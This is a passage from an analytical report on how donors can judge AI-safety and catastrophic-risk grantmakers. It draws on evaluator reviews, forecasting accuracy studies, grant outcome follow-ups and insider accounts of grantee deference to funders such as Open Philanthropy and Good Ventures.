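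Neither researcher had deep expertise in catastrophic risk, and this problem was harder to remedy. For one technical grant that they studied closely, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers, obtained references and made later funding depend on first-year performance. The researchers found no significant gaps in the argument for the grant. But they had to defer to Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises, so they could judge only whether the reasoning was logical and reasonably complete.

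The researchers could check more about one older grant because they knew the grantee. Longview had forecast what the organisation would achieve, and public information showed that it had done at least as well. This is better evidence of good judgement than well-kept records, though it comes from a single grant that Longview had helped to select for review. The researchers also found that Longview did not always make forecasts, and that by the time of the review it checked them only when renewing a grant.

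### Why both funds passed

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* gave the other fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, a more mixed assessment. It concluded that the fund attracted strong applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them, but needed to respond faster and keep fuller and better records of its reasoning. It attributed both problems to a surge in applications that the fund had struggled to handle.

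The researchers still recommended both funds because their standard was whether they knew of a clearly better option. They had originally asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but changed the standard after outside reviewers objected that nobody could meet it. They had examined only two funds in this area and could not justify ranking one above the other, so both passed. Their own pooled fund for catastrophic risks, the Risks and Resilience Fund, gave half of its money to each.

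The same standard could exclude a fund when a comparison was possible. In animal welfare, Giving What We Can's researchers did not recommend a grants programme run by Animal Charity Evaluators because they judged it slightly weaker than a rival. They might have recommended it if the rival had not existed. A recommendation in catastrophic risk therefore meant that Giving What We Can knew of nothing clearly better. A donor who saw only the label "top-rated fund" could easily assume it meant more than that.

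### What happened in 2026

The 2023 findings stayed in use for almost three years. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* covered only two global health organisations, and each evaluation took about 20 working days. Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and by then the fund had stopped publishing narrative reports.

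Both recommended funds announced their closure in 2026. Longview Philanthropy explained in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund needs sustained attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund partly blamed its closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. Several planned to keep making grants part-time elsewhere, including through Lightcone Commons.

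The evaluation of the old fund could not be applied to its successor. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* notes that the new fund has different managers and a narrower remit, and that the researchers would need a record of grants to review. The researchers were somewhat encouraged that the old fund's managers gave the new fund about $1 million that they could have granted themselves. This is weak evidence, because the former head of the old fund now advises the new one.

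Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the organisation approached eight potential evaluators in catastrophic risk for its 2026 round. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was "available and ready", and the researchers aimed to finish evaluating it by December. They did not name the other seven or explain why each was unavailable or not ready. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund once that fund has a track record, probably in early 2027. Some of the others may also be new or short of staff, so a donor can't infer that they had something to hide.

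Money that the Risks and Resilience Fund received before October 2026 still goes to the final grant rounds of the two closing funds. Some of the later money may go to the nuclear fund if that fund passes its evaluation, but not all of it, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk. Giving What We Can will hold the rest until it finishes its 2027 evaluations. For donors who do not want to wait, it lists three alternatives without recommending them: the Transformative AI Fund, the nuclear fund and a fund run by Founders Pledge.

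If no evaluator passes in 2027, Giving What We Can expects to choose projects itself in consultation with experts. That would leave one fewer intermediary between donors and projects, but the organization's researchers said in 2023 that they lacked deep expertise in making this kind of decision.

### What the check adds

An outside evaluation can serve many donors at once. The 2,171 donors to Longview's public fund in 2025 gave an average of about $690, far too little to justify separate investigations, and none of them could have demanded the internal files. From Townsend's report, they could learn about missing reservations, irregular forecasting and the fund's tendency to support projects that others would have funded anyway.

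Evaluations can also change behaviour. GiveWell made progress on all three weaknesses that Giving What We Can had identified in 2023. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* reports that Animal Charity Evaluators, which failed in 2023, adjusted its grants programme and passed in 2024. Criticism of the Long-Term Future Fund's written reasoning had less visible effect, since the fund stopped publishing narrative reports soon afterwards. The fund was short of staff, and Giving What We Can continued to recommend it.

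The evaluation is closer to another layer of deference than to an independent check on whether the grants reduce risk. In the technical case, Longview relied on its advisers, Giving What We Can relied on Longview and the same advisers, and the donor relied on Giving What We Can. Treating the two organisations' approval as separate opinions about the project would be double counting. When Longview closed its public fund, it pointed donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview had "not evaluated in depth" and which had been giving money to Longview's own fund.

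A hypothetical example shows how much a check of procedures might be worth. Suppose 90% of good funds and 60% of mediocre ones keep careful files. Learning that a fund's files are careful should raise a donor's confidence that the fund is good from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose that 80% of good funds and 40% of mediocre ones make accurate forecasts about their grantees, and that accuracy is unrelated to the quality of the files among funds of the same type. Good results on both tests would raise the donor's confidence to 75%. The example suggests that evaluators should spend more of their limited time comparing old forecasts with what grantees did. This takes less technical expertise than judging a research agenda, but it is possible only if the funds wrote their forecasts down and will let an outsider see the failures as well as the successes.

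## Follow-up studies: did grants and forecasts turn out as expected?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, once compared its staff's forecasts with what later happened. Its internal write-ups have an optional section where the investigator can give the probability that, for example, a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Coefficient does not appear to have published another such review since, so these results describe the organisation before its AI grants reached their present size.

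### How accurate Open Philanthropy's forecasts were

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.250. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217.

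Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is greatest when half of them do. Here 382 of the 743 predictions came true, so it was 0.514 × 0.486, or 0.250. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate what happens from what does not. Prieto put it at 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. The calibration error must then have been about 0.004, or a typical gap of six or seven percentage points.

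Perfect calibration would therefore have improved the score only from 0.217 to 0.213. Nearly all the room for improvement was in resolution. A forecaster who sorted predictions into two equal groups would have a resolution of 0.037 if 69% of one group and 31% of the other came true. The imaginary grantmaker in the earlier calculations, who was right 80% of the time, would have a resolution of 0.09 on evenly balanced questions.

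The staff were overconfident when they felt almost sure. Only slightly more than half of their eight predictions above 90% came true. If five of the eight came true, Prieto's method gives a 90% credible interval of roughly 35% to 83% for the underlying rate. The overconfidence is probably real, but eight predictions are too few to tell how large it was. Predictions of 10% or less averaged 6%, and 12% of them came true.

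Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, suspected that people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that good resolution takes research on each question. If so, the investigators could have done better with more effort, though Prieto was unsure it would be worth their time. Still, the forecasters already knew something about the grantees, having just investigated them.

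### Reasons to discount the score

The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have unintentionally chosen easy questions or settled ambiguous cases in their own favour. Some predictions also depended on what the funder or its advisers would think. One was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and another was a 75% chance that a trusted expert would rate the grantee's work "very good". An investigator who correctly predicted a renewal may have predicted only their own continued enthusiasm.

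Also, 602 of the 1,345 predictions that had come due had not been marked true or false, often because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal. If those 602 had an average Brier score of 0.29, the complete set would have been no better than saying 50% every time. Nothing suggests that their scores were that bad, but they were not a random sample.

The predictions covered all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including promises by companies to stop caging hens and trials of Covid vaccines. In about a quarter of its programme areas, the forecasts did no better than assigning 50% to every prediction. The overall score is therefore weak evidence about grants for existential risk.

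About half of the predictions looked no more than two years ahead, and many were about things like hiring staff or opening offices. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate, possibly because investigators made them only when the question looked manageable. An investigator could forecast all of this perfectly and still be wrong about whether the work reduced the risk.

### What GiveWell found when it could measure results

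GiveWell works in global health, where surveys and trials can show much more about results. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. The errors resembled Open Philanthropy's. Unlikely events happened more often than GiveWell's researchers had predicted, and likely events somewhat less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. The researchers also found that they and the charities often expected work to get done faster than it did.

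Some forecasts had no result because GiveWell had not finished the analysis that would settle them. In January 2022, for example, it funded a programme run by the charity Evidence Action that puts chlorine dispensers beside water sources. It gave a 60% chance that in April 2023 it would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as handing out cash. By then, it did not have enough new data to update its estimate.

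GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that only about a third of the expected number of people were chlorinating their water. The charity's own monitoring had shown much higher use. After a separate study in Kenya raised the first doubts, GiveWell paid an outside group to repeat the charity's monitoring in the same places under the same written rules. Most of the discrepancy apparently arose because the charity's monitors didn't follow those rules when choosing households or reading the chlorine tests. Three or four modest biases in the same direction combined to produce a large one.

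GiveWell has also started to review whole grants two or three years after making them. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, published in July 2025, covers two in Nigeria. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant for childhood vaccination to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, because the cost per child was half what it had assumed. Its estimate for a vitamin A programme fell from 2,200 deaths prevented to 450, after new data showed that fewer children were deficient and more were already getting supplements. Twelve days after publishing the reviews, GiveWell found a mistake that had made it understate the effect of its vaccination funding by roughly half.

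GiveWell chose grants for follow-up that were large or relevant to its next decisions, so its typical error could be smaller than the errors found here. Still, GiveWell is a careful evaluator and had good data, and it was wrong by a factor of about two in one case and five in another. Grantmakers in existential risk are unlikely to be more accurate, and they have no equivalent of a chlorine test with which to find their mistakes.

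### How 23 early grants turned out

The closest thing to an outcome study in existential risk is a 2021 review by the researcher Nuño Sempere, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He looked up what 23 grantees had produced in the two or more years since the Long-Term Future Fund awarded them grants in late 2018 and April 2019. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

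| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear grants did too, the share would be 74%. Leaving out the unclear grants gives 11 out of 17, or 65%, but with so few grants the fund's long-run rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to known successes (41%) than to the share of grants (48%).

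Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two online forums. He first assumed that grantees with no visible output had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grants with unclear outcomes were also larger on average than the others, so counting grants understates how much they matter to the fund's record.

Even the clear successes are limited. One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this as better than expected but noted that the videos' value depends on whether they lead people to become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure. Another grant kept a community centre in Moscow open until 2020. It did as well as expected, but much of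 the evidence came from the organiser.

The review did find one pattern that a donor could use, which is that grantees seemed to do significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they applied to do. Sempere pointed out a drawback of choosing people this way: they have to do the work unpaid first.

### Whether a low success rate is bad

Sempere found the results intuitively disappointing, but thought they might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. To see why, suppose a cautious fund succeeds with 80% of its grants, and each success is worth twice what a grant costs. A bolder fund succeeds with only 20%, but each success is worth 20 times the cost. The cautious fund produces 1.6 times as much value as it spends, and the bolder one 4 times. If the cautious fund's failures do no harm, the bolder fund falls behind only if each of its failures does harm worth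 more than three times the cost of a grant.

A low success rate doesn't show that a risky strategy is working, because a careless fund would have one too. The strategy's value depends on how large the successes are, and Sempere's top category could include both a project that slightly exceeded expectations and one that changed the field. The sample is also too small to reliably include rare successes. If one grant in 50 produces most of a fund's value, a sample of 23 grants has a 63% chance of containing no such grant.

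Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had done such a review. He kept his assessments of most individual grantees private, partly to spare people who had taken reasonable risks and failed, but shared them with some of the fund's managers.

### Whether reviewers can predict scientific results

Medical research provides a much larger test of whether experts can predict which projects will succeed, because the NIH keeps the review scores of grants it funded decades ago. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, describe two analyses of these data that seem to disagree. The first covered more than 130,000 grants made between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. This held among applicants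 with similar publication records, so the reviewers were not just rewarding past success.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, the range that matters in practice because the NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer, the more cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations at all.

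The two findings are compatible. In the first analysis, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, which is one-thirteenth of a standard deviation and explains less than 1% of the variation. Review scores can therefore help an agency that makes thousands of grants but be nearly useless for choosing between two good applications. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that reviewers can identify the top 2% and the weak applications, but cannot rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where the cut-off usually falls.

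One likely cause is that reviewers of the same application often disagree. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Grantmakers in AI safety may predict better because they investigate more fully, but no AI safety funder seems to have published a comparison of its early ratings with later results.

### Success stories and the missing failures

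Funders more often support their record with examples. The best known is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to MATS, then a side project of some students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

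The grant clearly came early and the organisation grew, but it is harder to say how much difference the grant made. MATS accepts only 4 to 7% of applicants, and those it accepts might well have found jobs in the field anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative than the 80% figure. Alexander Berger told the story in his annual letter, where he also disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager.

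In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) uses MATS as evidence that grantmakers have a strong record of starting important organisations. He had just left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation and was urging readers to consider becoming grantmakers. He wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, and suggested that people considering the career ask grantmakers for more examples. Neither he nor Berger lists the early grants that failed.

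Without such a list, success stories are very weak evidence of skill. Suppose an ordinary funder makes 100 speculative grants, each with a 3% chance of becoming a celebrated success, and a skilled funder makes 100 with a 6% chance each. The ordinary funder will have at least one success 95% of the time, and the skilled one 99.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, so hearing one such story should barely change a donor's opinion. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that are still visible. A donor who knew the number of successes and the number of grants would learn much more.

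Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a few successes can prove the value of its regranting programme, because most of the value of giving comes from rare hits. This is a fair argument about money already spent. If one grant did more good than all the others cost, the programme was worthwhile however many failed. It is a weaker argument for giving to the programme next year, because a donor needs to know whether the hit came from skill or luck.

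Manifund's main example also depends on how one measures a hit. In 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group. Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026, the year Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grants like shares in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a return of 53 times, which would make the regrantors' stake worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting has cost in total.

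If we count only Resolution's base grant of $108 million, the return falls to 36 times, and the stake is worth slightly less than the $5.2 million. A larger problem is that the "return" is another funder's grant. Unlike investors who sell shares at a profit, Timaeus's early backers receive no money, only evidence that Coefficient came to share their opinion. That evidence is partly circular if their grants influenced Coefficient. However, Manifund links to a dashboard of every regrant it has made, so a sceptical donor can look for the failures.

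### Reviews that include every grant

The blog Astral Codex Ten has gone further in following up its own grants programme, which has spent about $3 million on science, politics, AI safety and other causes. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* goes through the grants one by one, including those that went wrong. One researcher found his project harder than expected and returned the money. A campaign for a new voting system in Seattle failed, but the city council's rival proposal passed, and the blog's author could not decide whether that made the grant a success.

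The updates come mostly from the grantees, and six of the first 24 sent none. The author was most impressed by the lobbying groups but wondered whether lobbyists were better than scientists at sounding successful. He was disappointed that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, informal teams. Sempere's finding about experienced grantees is consistent with this, though credentials may also make success easier to see.

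Large funders have enough grants for a more rigorous review. Coefficient made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025 alone. An outsider who examined a random 50 of them could estimate the share that met their stated goals to within about 14 percentage points. Random selection would stop the funder from picking its favourites for review, and the reviewer could publish the totals without naming the grantees who fell short.

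Projects are hard to compare because their stated goals differ. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* tries to solve this by asking the same question about many AI safety projects: by the end of 2028, will a named outsider take a publicly documented action that relies on the project's work and requires real commitment? For Transluce, the outsider would be a leading AI company or a government institute that records its use of Transluce's tools in an official model evaluation. For ControlAI, it would be a member of a parliament who signs a public campaign statement. Passing citations and attention on social media do not count.

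Anyone will be able to check the answers in 2029 without relying on the grantee or the funder. The question is a poor fit for some projects, such as shared offices and other community resources. It also gives equal weight to very different commitments. Signing a statement is probably a smaller commitment for a parliamentarian than building an outsider's tools into its evaluations is for a company, so two projects with the same forecast may not be equally promising to a donor.

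## What people inside report, and which institutions gain or lose

The evidence about how people behave when one funder can decide whether they keep their jobs comes from people who have run charities, made grants or lost funding. Grant databases and forecasts show little about this. Most of the people giving these accounts have a stake in the argument, and some name no one.

### Grantees who adopt a funder's opinion

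Abraham Rowe (2025), in *On deference to funders*, wrote that effective altruist organisations defer to funders in a way he had not seen at other charities. Staff at other charities, he wrote, treat a funder as a useful outsider whose opinion of their work carries little weight. Within effective altruism, he had seen an organisation change its strategy because of about three sentences of written feedback, without first talking to the funder or anyone else. Two leaders had separately told him that they did not fully understand an argument but had moved heavily towards it because a funder believed it, and both decisions had large consequences. He also knew of a major grantmaker that evaluated projects mainly by relying on another funder's opinions, and the programmes it paid for achieved nothing, for reasons that insiders had foreseen.

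That last story matters most to donors, because anyone who gave through the grantmaker could easily have counted two opinions where there was one.

Rowe asked readers to treat his post as extremely low-confidence. He drafted it in November 2023, spent another hour on it in March 2025 and never finished it. He named no organisations in order to protect the people involved, so readers can't check the stories or tell how many organisations he was choosing from. He thought funders were often worth listening to, since they compare many projects and have less reason than a director to believe a plan will work.

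Ozzie Gooen replied that Open Philanthropy's power could explain more of this than respect for its judgement. An organisation that depends on one funder has good reason to do what the funder favours, even when it disagrees. Another commenter distinguished what organisations do from what their staff believe. People who adopt a plan for the money tend to persuade themselves that it is good. A dominant funder's opinion already determines much of what gets done, and the ideas it backs attract more discussion, so someone who also defers to that opinion when forming beliefs in effect counts it twice.

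The commenter suggested that people could give Open Philanthropy's opinions almost no weight in their own thinking, but that would discard whatever the funder knew. It is better to count the opinion once, but a director can do that only if they know why other organisations chose the same strategy, and those organisations may not know themselves.

Nick Laing, who runs a charity that gets only a minority of its money from effective altruists, could hardly believe Rowe's stories. His other funders had made useful suggestions but never asked for a major change of course. He did recognise the behaviour, which he called "chasing the money", and said that large international charities change their focus to get new grants. If so, grantees everywhere adapt to their funders, and effective altruism is unusual in that people in the movement also come to agree with the funders.

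### Bad news that funders do not hear

According to Rowe, funders also miss much of what a project's peers know. A director who reports a failure to a dominant funder may put everyone's job at risk, and one who criticises another group looks like a rival for its grant. He attributed most of the distortion to how directors frame things and what they leave out, and did not think they set out to mislead anyone. He believed that staff at many animal welfare organisations knew about sexual harassment by certain individuals for several years before the major funders did.

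Eleanor McAree, an animal welfare grantmaker and her team's portfolio manager, gave some support to this from the funder's side. A grantee had recently told her that a programme was not working as planned, which she found refreshing because it was so rare. The cheap-talk model predicts much the same, since directors who want more support than a funder would give have reason to slant their reports.

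Silence from a grantee is therefore weak evidence that a project has no serious problem. Suppose half of all projects have a serious problem and only one director in five would mention it. A funder who hears of none should lower their estimate of the probability of a problem from 50% to 44%. If four directors in five would mention it, the estimate should fall to 17%.

Rowe guessed that people working on catastrophic risks are franker than those in animal welfare or global health, because they care more about having accurate beliefs, even when these hurt their own project. He later commented that deference to funders was weaker in animal welfare. Existential-risk work may therefore have more deference and less concealment, but Rowe's examples of hidden bad news come from animal advocacy, so he gives little evidence for his guess about frankness.

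### The view from inside a funder

Hazell spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. In March 2026 he spent 20 minutes on a low-confidence estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. Manifund counted 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams by November, which suggests that the number has grown or that the bottom of his range was too low.

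Grantmakers cover broad areas. Hazell wrote that a grantmaker may know one or two subjects well but has to defer a decent amount on the rest. Grantmakers then have to persuade the people who approve grants. A proposal can look obviously good to someone who has spent months in a sub-field but not to a chief executive with many other duties, so a big part of the job is explaining proposals and advocating for them. Approvers therefore read a case for the grant written by its main supporter. A funder could balance this with little extra work by asking a second grantmaker to write the case against.

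Hazell also wrote that a badly worded email from a grantmaker can carry more weight than its author intends, which fits Rowe's story of the three sentences. But some changes that grantees make on a funder's advice will be improvements, because grantmakers can draw on what they have seen go wrong elsewhere. They suggest new roles to hire for, move money between parts of a budget, or tie later payments to milestones.

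He mainly argued that the field needs more grantmakers. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund turned down, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Even a week's shallow look at an area the team had never properly examined could turn up exciting opportunities. He also expected donors to give more if there were more skilled people to find and vet projects. He was recruiting for his own profession, but his admission that his former employer turned away good work is more credible because it reflects badly on that employer.

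Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, says hiring is slow because candidates often fall below a high bar and each recruit needs an experienced manager. Several of his hires joined straight from university or soon afterwards, and he says they directed large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. New staff like these would give each project more attention, but they would do less to correct shared mistakes if they learned the field from their colleagues.

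Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and once helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, rejects full-time grantmaking. In a 2026 conversation, he argued that people who specialize in giving money away lose the experience of doing the work. He thinks Coefficient stayed sound because many of its staff were also part-time researchers who published their ideas, which he says they have since stopped doing. That overstates the change, because Hazell points to recent public writing by two of Coefficient's grantmakers, though it deals more with their grantmaking than with the wider questions Habryka had in mind.

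Habryka himself has noted that a fund has to spend as long assessing a part-time grantmaker's judgement as a full-time one's, gets perhaps a quarter of an employee's work in return, and tends to lose that person sooner. As a compromise, full-time grantmakers could spend a year in a funded organisation every few years, which would give them direct experience but create some conflicts of interest.

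### The dispute over Good Ventures

In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, said it would stop funding a few sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and would not enter new ones for now. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and warned that its staff would face a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth".

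Habryka, whose organisation was among those that lost support, gave his explanation in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024, when he believes Moskovitz grew more worried about his reputation. He said that from then on a grant had to be good and carry little reputational risk, and this had to be obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode pretty one-sided and said that Habryka was unhappy about this too. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out.

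Moskovitz had already written that talk of "PR risk" was too narrow and that energy, attention, stress and political influence were also finite, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. In his own comments, Moskovitz wrote that he cared about where his responsibility lay and did not want to find out that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He said he had deferred to others for a long time, until there were too many small areas he felt unsure about. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* also thought that moral disagreement explained the cuts better than reputation did, but admitted knowing little of the background.

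A funder's motive for declining makes little difference to a grantee who loses money, but it matters more to donors who read grants as signals. Those donors learn something about a project's quality if the funder declined because the project was weak, but not if it declined out of conscience or to avoid an argument. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore research on whether AI systems could be owed moral concern, but Good Ventures did not want to fund it, and the staff invited other donors to step in. An outsider would have been wrong to treat the missing grants as a judgment of the research's quality.

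In November 2024, Habryka and Muehlhauser argued about the size of the effect. Muehlhauser confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy. He added that his team recommended such work to other donors, and that millions of dollars were available for it but few proposals were good enough. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy was mostly unaware of the people who could do such work, partly because of its earlier choices. Both could be right, since a funder known to avoid an area will attract few proposals in it.

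They also disagreed about how far other donors could fill the gaps. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided around 95% of the roughly $600 million a year in giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own team, which Habryka admitted knowing less about. The figure can't describe 2025, because other donors gave more than $200 million through the organisation that year, which would be 5% only if the total exceeded $4 billion. If Good Ventures still gave about $600 million, its share was closer to three-quarters, although much of the outside money went to global health.

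In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing again to consider funding research on the moral status of AI and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Groups in these areas had lost a possible funder and regained it within about 16 months, though the case for their work had hardly changed.

### How much such testimony can support

Rowe's stories can show that something happens but not how often. Six examples would be alarming from someone who has watched ten organisations, but might not be from someone who has watched 200. Because he gave no names, a second witness could be describing the same case, so another story does not always add evidence.

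Anonymity also makes criticism harder to trust. Some people criticise grants from throwaway accounts because they fear losing funding if they use their own names. That fear may be justified, but readers can't judge these critics' records, and the critics lose nothing by being wrong. One who described an "inner circle" of funders and grantees later retracted a statement after someone challenged it, and removed an anecdote on request.

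Complaints from unsuccessful applicants are weak evidence about whether the decision was right. Suppose 60% of applicants whom a funder wrongly turns down would call the process unfair, as would 50% of those it rightly turns down. A complaint then multiplies the odds that the rejection was wrong by only 1.2. Letters and emails that a complainant publishes are stronger evidence, because readers can judge the reasons for themselves.

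Statements that count against the speaker deserve the most weight. Moskovitz conceded that his decisions had a chilling effect on what people at Open Philanthropy felt able to do, though he had not intended this and promised to try to reduce it. Points that opponents agree on are also fairly reliable. Habryka and Muehlhauser both accepted that Good Ventures had declined some work for reasons other than cost-effectiveness, but they disagreed about how much this mattered.

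### Whether funders favour research because researchers staff them

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington that stopped operating in 2025 after the main AI safety funders declined to fund it. He then asked why the field paid for about three times as much governance research as political advocacy, and suspected that grantmakers prefer the kind of work they have done themselves.

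To test this, he went through the public biographies of grant staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of five advocates. He counted 19 researchers by a similar method, or almost four for each advocate.

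The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on how the five borderline cases are classified. It is 2.2 to 1 if all five count fully as advocates and 8.6 to 1 if they all count as researchers. Green-Lowe also counted recent graduates as researchers and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. On any of these counts, few people had long experience of politics.

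It is less clear that this staffing caused the pattern of grants. Green-Lowe himself estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Funders who hired at random from that field would employ about 18 researchers among the 24 full-time equivalents he counted, and he found 19. A field that began among academics could have produced both the staff and the grants. The two could still reinforce each other if grantmakers with research backgrounds mostly fund researchers, some of whom become the next grantmakers. Comparing how grantmakers with different backgrounds scored the same applications would test this better.

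Green-Lowe also objected that no major funder scored applications against written criteria. He had spent five years reviewing grant applications for homelessness services, where a programme earned a set number of points for things like enrolling clients in health insurance. Open Philanthropy listed criteria for AI governance grants but weighed them as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers each gave an application one overall score from −5 to +5, and at one time the fund supported those averaging above 2.9.

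One grantmaker told him that explicit targets would encourage padding, such as hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. He answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the total if they wrote down why. That would give outsiders a record to examine, which most funders lack. The record would not make the scores accurate, because scoring a meeting's quality is another judgement, unlike counting how many people a shelter housed. Reviewers agree most easily about track records, which newcomers do not have.

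Commenters who disputed Green-Lowe's remedy mostly doubted that funders could solve the problem by hiring. They wrote that assessing candidates takes time from grantmaking and that few qualified people want the job full time. Green-Lowe suggested recruiting from mainstream foundations and leaving technical questions to part-time advisers. A grant manager who read his draft warned that public criticism would make experienced political staff harder to attract. Open Philanthropy had hired a policy specialist in April 2025, shortly after turning down Green-Lowe's group.

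### Why advocacy groups get turned down

The answers that Green-Lowe received, which he published or described, allow a rough test of his explanation.

| Funder | What it told the Center for AI Policy | What the answer points to |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Donor money for lobbying groups is scarce, partly for tax reasons, and the group's political skills and record were not strong enough | Legal limits and a judgement of the group |
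| Longview | It had more promising policy projects than its donors could fund | Limited money and a comparison |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No reason in its letter; one manager later worried that the group blurred extinction with lesser risks | Disagreement about strategy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Other policy groups were better; one recommender had mainly deferred to people in Washington | A comparison and deference |
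| Macroscopic | No reason, after discussion with advisers | Unknown |

Only one answer shows open deference. That recommender deferred to people who knew Washington, as Green-Lowe wanted funders to do more often. Macroscopic may also have deferred to its advisers. Short, polite letters can leave out the real reason, but these are better evidence of ordinary disagreement about the group's merits than of a dislike of advocacy.

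American law also makes lobbying harder to fund. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may lobby only within limits, while organisations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face tight restrictions on paying for lobbying. But *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its lobbying and its charitable arms, so the funder had no general rule against supporting lobbying.

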